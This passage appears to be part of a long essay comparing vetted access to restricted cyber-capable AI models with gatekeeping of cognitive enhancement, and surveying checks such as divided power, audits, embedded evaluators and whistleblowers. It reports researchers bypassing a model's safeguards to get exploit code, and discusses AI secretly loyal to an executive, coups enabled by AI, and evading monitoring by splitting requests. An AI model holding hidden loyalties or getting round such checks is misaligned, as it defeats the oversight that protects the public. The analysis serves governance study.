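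Willison (2026), an independent developer, defended the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He argued that the industry needed time to prepare because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not released the model, so he had to rely on the company's own account of what it could do.

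About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It therefore chose them largely for what they protect, and required them to meet its security standards before starting.

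Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

This is a compromise between a small trusted group and general access. A few organisations get access early and use the time to make everyone safer. This works for software because a repair protects everyone who installs it, whatever attackers later learn to do. A gatekeeper could try something similar with enhancement by first enhancing people who design vaccines. But nobody could list in advance all the weaknesses in a government or a bank that an ambitious recipient might exploit, so defenders could never be sure they had finished.

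The restriction also gave Anthropic power over other companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Security firms that got it might build products that their competitors couldn't match. Axios adds that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. A gatekeeper that charges for access has a reason to admit customers who pay well, and a gatekeeper that charged for cognitive enhancement would have the same reason.

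### Identity checks at OpenAI

OpenAI tried to admit far more people. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February and expanded it in April from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief. OpenAI says access should depend on who is using the system, how they use it and what "trust signals" are available.

At the basic level of OpenAI's scheme, users prove their identity and then get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. Willison (2026) reports that they submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes. Users in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained specially for security work. They have to apply for it separately, which made Willison doubt that the approach was very different from Anthropic's. The two companies did differ in how many users they admitted,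 as Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

An identity check makes bad behaviour riskier, because the police can look for someone whose name they know, but it doesn't show what a person wants. As in the earlier model of imitation, this risk may make bad users behave well, so they go undetected. The check may be good enough for a tool that OpenAI can withdraw. It would not deter a foreign intelligence officer with a convincing passport, because no court is likely to reach them.

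### The government joins in

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that gave the government a role in these decisions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

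Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory restriction under a different power, export control. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two versions of a model that Anthropic had just released, wherever they lived. Claude Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

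Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls like this.

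Nationality is a poor guide to values. The order would have admitted Ana Montes, the American who spied for Cuba for 16 years, and excluded a Canadian engineer protecting a hospital in Ohio. Nationality is a better guide to who might be forced to hand over what they learn, since a foreign government has more power over its own citizens than over Americans.

The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those of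 other public models. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

The government's worry had some basis, since Anthropic itself concedes that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get past. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process. It complained that officials had recalled a product with hundreds of millions of users because of one narrow weakness, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing anything.

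Two weeks later the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 100 organisations got it back, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable for a few more days. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government had approved its users. Officials evidently trusted a list of known organisations more than technical limits on what unapproved users could do.

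The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

OpenAI went through a milder version of this. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 government-approved customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI said that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, and that it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

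It was also hard to find out how to get onto the government's list. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warned companies that the criteria for becoming a trusted partner were undefined, even though early access could give their competitors an advantage. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* later described membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

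Secret criteria are most harmful when the gatekeeper is in a dispute with someone it is judging. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they failed to agree on limits to the military use of its models, and Anthropic had sued. With no published standard to compare the June order with, nobody outside the government could rule out retaliation. The dispute doesn't show that the order was retaliation, though, and the government also put pressure on OpenAI.

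### Giving people the results instead of the model

In August Anthropic began to offer more limited access to Claude Mythos 5. A customer could have the model scan her company's code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but could not ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting someone instruct a model directly.

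In October Anthropic expanded its scheme for direct access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access is for people who protect systems, and is the only tier open to individuals.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. Each can have up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

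By November, Anthropic was offering a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations through this programme and a similar one for life scientists. OpenAI also seems to have kept a separate model for security work, since Anthropic's comparison with its rivals lists GPT-6 Cyber alongside the general GPT-6 Astra.

| Scheme | Who decides | What they check | How they monitor use | Can they withdraw access? | Is there an appeal? |
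|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, later with the US government | Importance of the organisation's software; its security | Unclear for the first model | Yes | Unclear |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Identity; more evidence of security work for higher tiers | OpenAI may restrict uses it cannot see | Yes | Unclear |
| Commerce Department order | The department | Nationality | Left to Anthropic | Yes, at once | Anthropic negotiated with officials |
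| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | The US government approves OpenAI's customers | Criteria not public | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| White House trusted partners | The US government and developers | Criteria not public | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Identity, business registration, stated work, skills, security | Stored records, automatic flags, human review | Yes, at Anthropic's "sole discretion" | None described, but applicants can try again after seven days |

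Withdrawal is easy in these schemes because customers use a model without ever holding a copy of it.

### Whether anyone checks values

None of these schemes has a published test of what a user would do if nobody were watching. The government's criteria are not public, so officials may consider more than the table shows. But officials who approve organisations from a list have little opportunity to judge the people who work there.

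Anthropic's programme has the most detailed rules. Individuals show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and all applicants describe their work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Independently checked evidence is hard to fake, but it shows only who applicants are and what they can do. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, while investigations for a top-secret clearance take far longer and still fail to identify some untrustworthy people.

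Two of the requirements come closer to testing character. Organisations in the higher tiers must confirm that they run background checks on staff, although Anthropic takes their word for it. A security firm can also qualify by showing that it was recently credited in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The credit is evidence of good conduct, since the firm reported a flaw it could have sold to criminals, but it doesn't show how many other flaws the firm found and kept to itself.

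The programme also bans any request with "stated malicious intent", which will catch only people careless enough to state it.

Another version of the rules, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), says the company might turn an organisation down if someone could compel it to share its access, or if the work is ultimately for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It is much easier to find out who has power over an applicant in these ways than to find out what the applicant wants. People deciding who receives cognitive enhancement could usefully ask the same questions, because a kind and honest recipient might still obey a dictator who rules the country where her parents live.

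Choosing organisations means that the gatekeeper never meets most of the people who receive the ability. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into the top tier. Suppose 200 organisations each filled their 25 places there. That would be 5,000 people. If just one in 1,000 would misuse the model given a good opportunity, there would be about five of them, and the chance that there was at least one would be

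1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

Employers provide some protection, because a bank's engineer has colleagues, a manager and a job to lose. Anthropic's rules also require red teams to get approval before each test from someone with authority over the system. But organisations, like people, can change for the worse. A less scrupulous owner could buy a security firm months after it passed the checks, and the firm's name and registration number could stay the same.

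### Records, leaks and switching off

Anthropic can observe the use of its models far more closely than anyone can observe a person's thinking. By default, it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety. Automatic systems flag suspicious requests, and people review the flags. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may limit its more permissive models for customers whose use it can't see.

These records have gaps. Some of Anthropic's customers are exempt and can use the models without any stored record. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on systems they control, where automatic monitoring would still run. Someone who spread misuse over six months would leave only a small part of it in any 30-day record.

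A complete record would not settle what a user intends either. An engineer at a water company might ask a model to prove that a flaw in a pump controller is real. Her request would look the same whether she meant to send the proof to the manufacturer or sell it to an extortionist.

Restricting access to a model also fails if unauthorised people get in. *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, includes the headline of a report that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos. The headline doesn't identify what failed, and different failures would need different remedies. Screening or supervision was poor if an approved employee shared her login, but even perfect judgement of her character would not have prevented a stranger from stealing it.

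Anthropic's current rules address stolen access more than misuse by approved users. Organisations in the higher tiers must use phishing-resistant logins and devices they control. From 15 December, Defense Access users also need phishing-resistant logins.

The June order shows how quickly a gatekeeper can cut people off. Anthropic began withdrawing two models from users worldwide on the day it received the letter. The withdrawal was also crude, because Anthropic could exclude foreigners only by excluding Americans too, including the defenders it had chosen for Glasswing.

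After the model was switched off, users still knew what they had learned from it. Anthropic had already reported that finding flaws was quicker than checking and repairing them. A partner that lost access on 12 June would still have known about any unrepaired flaws it had found, and the order would not have stopped it from misusing that knowledge.

### How far the comparison with enhanced people reaches

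The schemes are most useful as evidence about gatekeepers. Within five months of Trusted Access for Cyber opening, applicants were lobbying, the companies had money at stake, and the government had taken over some of the decisions without publishing its criteria. None of this depended on the ability being in a computer rather than a brain. Strong cognitive enhancement would bring larger rewards to those who received it, and whoever chose the recipients would face more pressure.

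The schemes are less informative about how to control recipients, because a gatekeeper can do things with a model that it can't do with a person. Fable 5, for example, blocks certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, or passes them to a weaker model. No treatment could make someone a brilliant doctor while leaving her unable to think about biological weapons. Anthropic can also keep a model on its own premises and send customers only the finished work, as it does when it returns a list of repairs. A gatekeeper couldn't do this with an enhanced person, who takes her abilities home and can use them for anything that interests her.

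Cognitive enhancement also differs from restricted model access because the recipient is a person rather than a company. A company that abuses its access can lose contracts and be sued, and its competitors may have access too. Apple, Google and Microsoft all belong to Glasswing, and each has good reason to notice if another behaves badly. An enhanced person might have no one equally capable watching her, and could have plans she never had to explain to a colleague.

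A Glasswing partner's advantage may disappear within a year, once other companies have similar models. A partner with bad intentions therefore can't wait long for a better opportunity, so a year of good behaviour is somewhat stronger evidence of good intentions than it would be for someone whose enhancement lasts for life. But Anthropic offered Mythos Preview users an upgrade to Mythos 5, and is moving them into the new programme without making them reapply. A partner that expects a more powerful model every few months has a reason to behave well until it gets the one it wants.

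## Limits that do not depend on anyone's values

Screening, monitoring and vetted access are meant to keep great abilities away from people who would abuse them. None of these methods is reliable, so a society also needs limits that hold even if a recipient turns out to be ruthless. Constitutions already contain such limits, because their drafters expected some rulers to be bad.

### Madison's argument

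James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist No. 51* (1788). He wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Since they aren't, a government must be able to control the people and must also control itself. Madison thought the main control on a government was its dependence on the people, but that experience had shown that other precautions were needed too. He wanted to divide power among several departments and give the officials in each the means and a personal motive to resist the others.

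The argument needs four premises:

1. No single office has enough power to do great harm without the help or consent of other offices.
2. People in the other offices notice when someone is taking more power than she should have.
3. They would lose by letting her take it, so they have a selfish reason to stop her.
4. They have the means to stop her. In the words of *Federalist 51*, the defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack".

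If all four premises are true, a bad president can do only limited damage. Madison doesn't state the premise about noticing, perhaps because he was writing about people of roughly equal ability.

The premise that others will recognise a power grab is the first to fail when one person is far more able than everyone else. A senator can resist a power grab only if he recognises it, and the overseers of an enhanced person might see everything she does without understanding where it leads. The premise that others have the means to stop her also fails, because a defence that works against ordinary politicians may not work against her. Their selfish motive to resist partly remains. A minister still loses if she pushes him aside, but she may be able to convince him that he will gain.

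Dividing power is the most reliable safeguard because it depends more on rules and locks than on anyone's judgement. A recipient with no authority to move public money cannot move it, however clever she is, unless she deceives, bribes or persuades someone who has that authority. The safest limits are therefore ones that other people can apply without out-thinking her.

### Why coups have needed many people

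Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what might happen if AI removed this dependence. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very few soldiers. Sixty overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But they succeeded only because the rest of the army stood aside, either because it feared bloodshed or because the outcome already looked settled. Afterwards, the new rulers needed officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

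This check does depend on values, but on those of thousands of ordinary people rather than those of the person at the top. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could weaken it.

The most visible case is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president might insist that military robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief, and an army afraid of falling behind a rival might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order.

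An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might have the company's systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which would eventually control weapons.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large an advantage this could be. The biggest AI company might have about 10²³ calculations per second available by 2030, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

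10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

workers of at least expert ability. The range is so wide that the estimate is only a rough guide, and it assumes an efficiency that nobody has demonstrated. But even the lower figure would let one person replace a very large staff, including everyone who might have refused an order or warned the newspapers.

The report's scenarios are imagined, and all of them require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. The historical part of the argument is stronger. If rulers have needed other people's cooperation, then replacing those people removes a check on their power, even if no constitution mentions that check.

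Davidson and colleagues recommend three kinds of safeguard. Developers and governments should agree on rules, for example that AI must obey the law and that nobody may command enough military AI to stage a coup alone. Developers should enforce these rules by training models to refuse requests that break them, logging how the models are used, and letting auditors look for hidden loyalties. Several independent groups should share information, decisions and access to the most capable models.

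Davidson and colleagues think that safeguards would help even against a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup, though they accept that such a leader might remove them. For instance, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract on its own. They also think that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so it is worth preventing such opportunities.

### Exclusive users of AI and enhanced people

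Some of these safeguards work only on a tool. Others also apply to a person.

| Safeguard | Someone with sole use of a powerful AI | An enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into the ability | The developer can train the AI to refuse certain requests | None |
| Records | The developer can log every request | Overseers see only what she writes, says or does |
| Approval by several people | The developer can require it before the AI acts | Useful only where she needs money, equipment or a signature |
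| Sharing the ability with rivals | Possible within days | Possible only by enhancing more people |
| Withdrawal | The developer can close the account | An employer can take away her job but not her intelligence |
| Need for helpers | AI may replace them | She still needs them, though she may recruit them easily |

An enhanced person is much harder to control directly than an AI, but on her own she is less dangerous in one respect, because she cannot copy herself. She has one body and 24 hours in a day, so she would need soldiers and officials to take over a country, just as earlier plotters did. This limit disappears if she also has a powerful AI, so a gatekeeper should be especially reluctant to let one person have both enhancement and such an AI.

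Someone else can also have exclusive use of an enhanced person's abilities. A president with the only enhanced adviser in the country would have much the same advantage as a president with the only advanced AI.

### Dividing decisions

A two-person rule prevents anyone from taking a dangerous step alone. In a missile silo, two officers must turn keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Davidson and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI companies, such as requiring several people to approve any use of a model that has no safeguards. They acknowledge that two people might conspire. The second person also often signs without looking because he trusts the first.

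A large difference in ability also weakens checks that require several people's approval. Suppose an ordinary fraudster has a 10 per cent chance of getting any given official to approve a false payment. If two officials decide independently, his chance of getting both signatures is 0.1², or 1 per cent. If a recipient can persuade any official 90 per cent of the time, a second signature reduces her chance of success only to 0.9², or 81 per cent. It would take 44 signatures to bring it down to 1 per cent. A fixed limit on the size of payments would work better, because an official can check an amount against a limit without listening to her reasons.

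A government can also let recipients give advice but no orders. But a minister who always follows his adviser's recommendations has in practice handed her his authority. Parliament could check how often he rejects her advice, and require him to write down his own view before he hears hers. He would then sometimes reject good advice because he didn't understand it.

A bar on holding office goes further by keeping recipients out of positions where they could give orders. Courts can enforce it fairly easily because officeholders are publicly known, but it does not stop a recipient from ruling through a friend.

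It is just as important to stop one person from holding jobs that are meant to check each other. Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson run both its trading in Singapore and the office that recorded and settled the trades. He hid his losses in an account meant for correcting errors. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors warned that he could override the controls, and recommended separating the two jobs. But they had no power to enforce this, and the bank had still not properly separated the jobs when it collapsed in February 1995, with losses of more than £800 million. Leeson did this without cognitive enhancement, so an enhanced person with the same two jobs could probably have hidden far more.

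Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to separate duties in a similar way. One team would write the rules for a model's behaviour, another would turn those rules into training data, and a third would train the model. A member of only one team would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty. A recipient allowed to move between the teams could undo this protection.

### Terms and access that expire

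A fixed term limits how long anyone can use a position to gain more power. If a plan needs ten years and the post lasts two, the recipient has to finish it from outside or rely on her successor. A gatekeeper can also rotate the recipient's supervisors so that she has to keep winning over new people, although each new supervisor will know less about her work than the person they replace.

The drawback of short terms is that recipients who are about to leave have less to lose, as with Brazil's second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan found that being able to run again reduced corruption more where voters had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. This suggests that the prospect of another term matters most where other checks are weak. A government that imposes short terms on recipients should therefore investigate their work after they leave and be able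 to punish any wrongdoing it finds.

Access to an AI model can have an end date too. If access lapses unless several people agree to renew it, the recipient has to persuade them, and a gatekeeper who is unsure doesn't have to act. But renewal may become automatic once a ministry depends on the recipient's work. With an enhanced person, only her post, staff and security clearance can expire, because the enhancement stays with her.

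### What audits achieved in Brazil

Some of the best evidence on outside checks comes from the Brazilian audits that produced the figures on mayors. From 2003 the central government chose municipalities by lottery, sent auditors to examine how they had spent federal money, and published the results online. Mayors could not predict when they would be audited, and researchers can use the lottery to separate the effect of an audit from other differences between towns.

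Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared towns audited before the municipal elections with towns audited afterwards. The audits reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 per cent, and by more in towns with a radio station. Voters evidently needed to hear about the results before they could act on them.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, estimated that the audits reduced corruption by R$567,135 a year per municipality, including their effect on other places. The auditors found that officials had diverted 30 per cent of the funds examined, and an average municipality received R$15 million a year in federal transfers. If officials diverted 30 per cent of all transfers, about R$4.5 million would go missing each year, and the audits would have prevented roughly an eighth of that loss.

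The improvement has two main explanations. Voters may have replaced corrupt mayors with more honest ones, or mayors may have behaved better because they expected another audit. Only the second would work without anybody's values improving.

A reduction of an eighth is worthwhile when the harm is stolen money, but it would be little protection against a coup. The auditors also had an easier task than anyone auditing a recipient of enhancement would have, because they could check whether a road that had been invoiced was ever built. They had no financial tie to the mayors they investigated, and prosecutors could use their findings.

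### The promises of September 2026

AI companies have recently agreed to outside checks of their own. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it commits each company to four layers of control:

- controls on its models during training and use
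- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The design is sensible and resembles how large companies already handle financial risk, but enforcement is weak. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results. It also doesn't define who counts as independent or what an auditor must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so it could profit from stricter standards, but the gap she points to is real.

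The Accord suggests that governments may later turn its steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) states that a new federal task force will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. For now, the president calls the approach "self-policing".

The Accord also doesn't call for outside auditors to check whether an AI is secretly loyal to a company's chief executive, though they might discover it. It mentions hacking and biological and chemical threats, and it calls for companies to make sure that their technology behaves as intended, but such an AI would be behaving as the chief executive intended.

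Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could see more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using them on 12 September, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. A month later, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have offices, company computers and access to internal systems, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

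METR has shown that it will contradict a company that cooperates with it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey with imprecise questions. In a later investigation, METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the redacted, published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

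The evaluators' independence is also a difficulty, because the companies choose them. METR's *Featured Research* page explains that METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business.

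Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

The Brazilian programme had a lottery, auditors from outside the town hall, published reports, and voters and courts that could respond. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, choose their evaluators and have considerable control over what the evaluators see, and no law requires the companies to continue being evaluated. The evaluators also examine the companies more than their customers. They cannot read customer data, so they are unlikely to notice if a bank or a government is using a model to gain power.

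### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can expose a plan that auditors would never have thought to look for. Protection usually means a secure way to report and a ban on punishing the person who does. The chance that someone speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. If each person who knows about a plot independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so is

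1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

If only five people know a secret and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. This is another reason to worry about AI that replaces staff. Better protection for people who report would help, but even if it raised each person's chance of reporting to 10 per cent, all five would still keep the secret about 59 per cent of the time.

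Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could alert independent groups whenever someone asks for help with a coup. But a careful plotter would split the plan into innocent-looking requests, and a system secretly loyal to the plotter would not send an alert.

An enhanced person may not need to confide in anyone until late in her plan, and her assistants might each know only one harmless part of it. A report is also useful only if the person who receives it takes it seriously. A colleague reported his suspicions about Ana Montes, but she spied for another five years.

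### Giving rivals the same ability

Most of these mechanisms fail because the recipient is more able than the people checking her. Giving her rivals the same enhancement reduces that gap. Like the other departments in Madison's argument for the separation of powers, her rivals already have a motive to resist her. Enhancement gives them a better chance of noticing what she is doing and the means to resist it.

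Davidson and colleagues think how widely an AI ability should be shared depends on the ability. They would keep military AI away from the public but have several government bodies oversee it. AI that finds software flaws should go first to people who protect important systems. They would share AI that gives strategic advice as widely as possible, ideally with everyone. If that proved too dangerous, they would still share it with employees, auditors, all the political parties and trusted foreign governments. They strongly recommend against letting one person or group have sole access to any of these abilities.

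The advice about strategy is plausible and the most relevant to enhanced people. A party leader with a brilliant plan for winning an election gains little if her opponents' plans are just as good. Sharing is a weaker defence against an engineered disease, as is general access to enhancement.

Sharing works only if it is fairly equal. If two parties have the same AI model but one can afford a thousand times as much computing power, that party will still get better advice. Sharing among rivals also creates more recipients, each of whom might be dangerous.

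### An enhanced adviser to a prime minister

Suppose a prime minister hires the country's only enhanced strategist. After a year she becomes convinced that the country would do better if his party never lost another election, and he readily agrees. She designs four measures to pass over three years. They would move the electoral commission into a ministry to save money, change how the state pays for local newspapers, shorten the voter registration period, and make senior judges retire earlier. Each has a respectable justification, and other democracies have done something similar.

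A bar on holding office would not affect an enhanced adviser who doesn't want office. She has no authority to sign anything, but the prime minister signs whatever she drafts. Separating advice from authority protects the public when an adviser deceives her employer, but not when he wants the same thing she does.

A second minister's signature adds little, since that minister belongs to the same party and would also benefit. If her contract ended after two years, she would leave a written plan that any competent official could finish. Auditors who picked her memos at random would probably find an accurate calculation of how much money the electoral commission could save. Nobody would blow the whistle, because only two people know how the measures fit together.

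The government could dismiss her, but the prime minister does not want to. The power to dismiss her would have to belong to someone else, such as a parliamentary committee on which the opposition has half the seats. The committee would still need a reason to act, and dismissing her would not repeal the measures parliament had already passed.

Two limits would work better. Parliament could require a two-thirds majority for any change to how the country runs elections or appoints judges. Opposition members could vote against her plan without understanding it. They would only need to suspect that a change proposed by their opponents was bad for them. She might respond by offering them something they wanted, or by designing measures that, like the newspaper subsidy, don't legally count as changes to elections.

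The other limit is to give the opposition its own enhanced strategist and copies of all the proposals. He could study the four measures and explain in public what they would do together. Voters might not follow the whole argument, but they would hear it from someone as capable as whoever wrote the plan. The opposition's strategist would also have a strong motive to find the plan, since his own side would lose by it. The two strategists could still collude, as any recipients set to watch each other might.

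If the strategist were an AI model instead, the government could immediately give the opposition the same model. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers train government AI not to serve a party's interests. The prime minister could get around that training by asking about each measure separately, so they recommend keeping records of how officials use such systems and having several independent people review them. In this case the reviewers would have to include members of the opposition, because officials chosen by the prime minister might see nothing wrong.

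Both limits have drawbacks. A two-thirds rule would also block useful reforms, including some proposed by an honest strategist. Neither limit would help much if a strategist persuaded the prime minister to do something sudden that parliament never votes on. If the prime minister ordered the army into the capital, for example, the outcome would depend on whether the soldiers obeyed.

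## The rights of recipients and the authority of gatekeepers

Most checks on recipients would fall on people who have done nothing wrong and would never abuse their abilities. A recipient might have to see a psychologist every year, let auditors read her letters and stay out of politics for life. Courts normally restrict someone's freedom only after a crime, or on evidence that this person is planning one. But a health authority can quarantine a traveller who caught a dangerous disease through no fault of her own, and an airline pilot has to pass regular medical examinations. Quarantine ends when the danger of infection does, and a pilot who dislikes the examinations can stop flying, but someone with edited genes cannot stop being enhanced.

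### A volunteer, a soldier and an embryo

Suppose a thirty-year-old mathematician volunteers for permanent enhancement and agrees in writing to lifelong monitoring. Her consent does much to justify the yearly interviews and the inspection of her bank accounts, because she knew about them and could have declined and kept her old life. It is a weaker justification for checks that nobody could have described to her, such as a scan of her moods by a machine invented thirty years later. Her consent would also justify less if all her competitors were already enhanced and refusing would have ended her career.

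Suppose a mathematician agreed to be monitored as a condition of enhancement and, ten years later, wants the monitoring to stop. Volunteers in medical research can normally leave a trial whenever they like, but they don't usually leave with an ability that might endanger other people. The gatekeeper could treat her agreement like Ulysses' order to his sailors to keep him tied to the mast, whatever he said once he heard the Sirens. Such promises are easiest to enforce when the later self is less competent, as when a patient asks his doctor in advance to ignore what he says during a manic episode. But enhancement has probably made the mathematician more competent than she was when she signed.

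Her request is also weak evidence that her values have changed. Suppose 4 per cent of recipients are bad, as in the earlier model of monitoring. Half of the bad ones ask to leave, and so do 10 per cent of the good ones, who are simply tired of being watched. The share of bad recipients among those who ask is then

0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17 per cent.

About five out of six would be harmless. The harmful share could be even smaller, because a careful imitator would avoid drawing attention to herself.

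A reasonable compromise would let a recipient withdraw from the most intrusive checks, such as brain scans. She would then lose whatever she had received on condition of accepting them, including her post, her security clearance and access to any powerful AI model. The gatekeeper could still use checks that never depended on her consent, such as the audits that apply to anyone who runs a bank. If she had an implant, he could offer to switch it off.

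This would leave a highly enhanced private citizen with hardly anyone watching her. To prevent that, the gatekeeper would have to enforce the agreement against her will for the rest of her life. John Stuart Mill thought society should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up forever. Monitoring is far milder than slavery, but Mill's objection grows stronger as the monitoring takes over more of her life.

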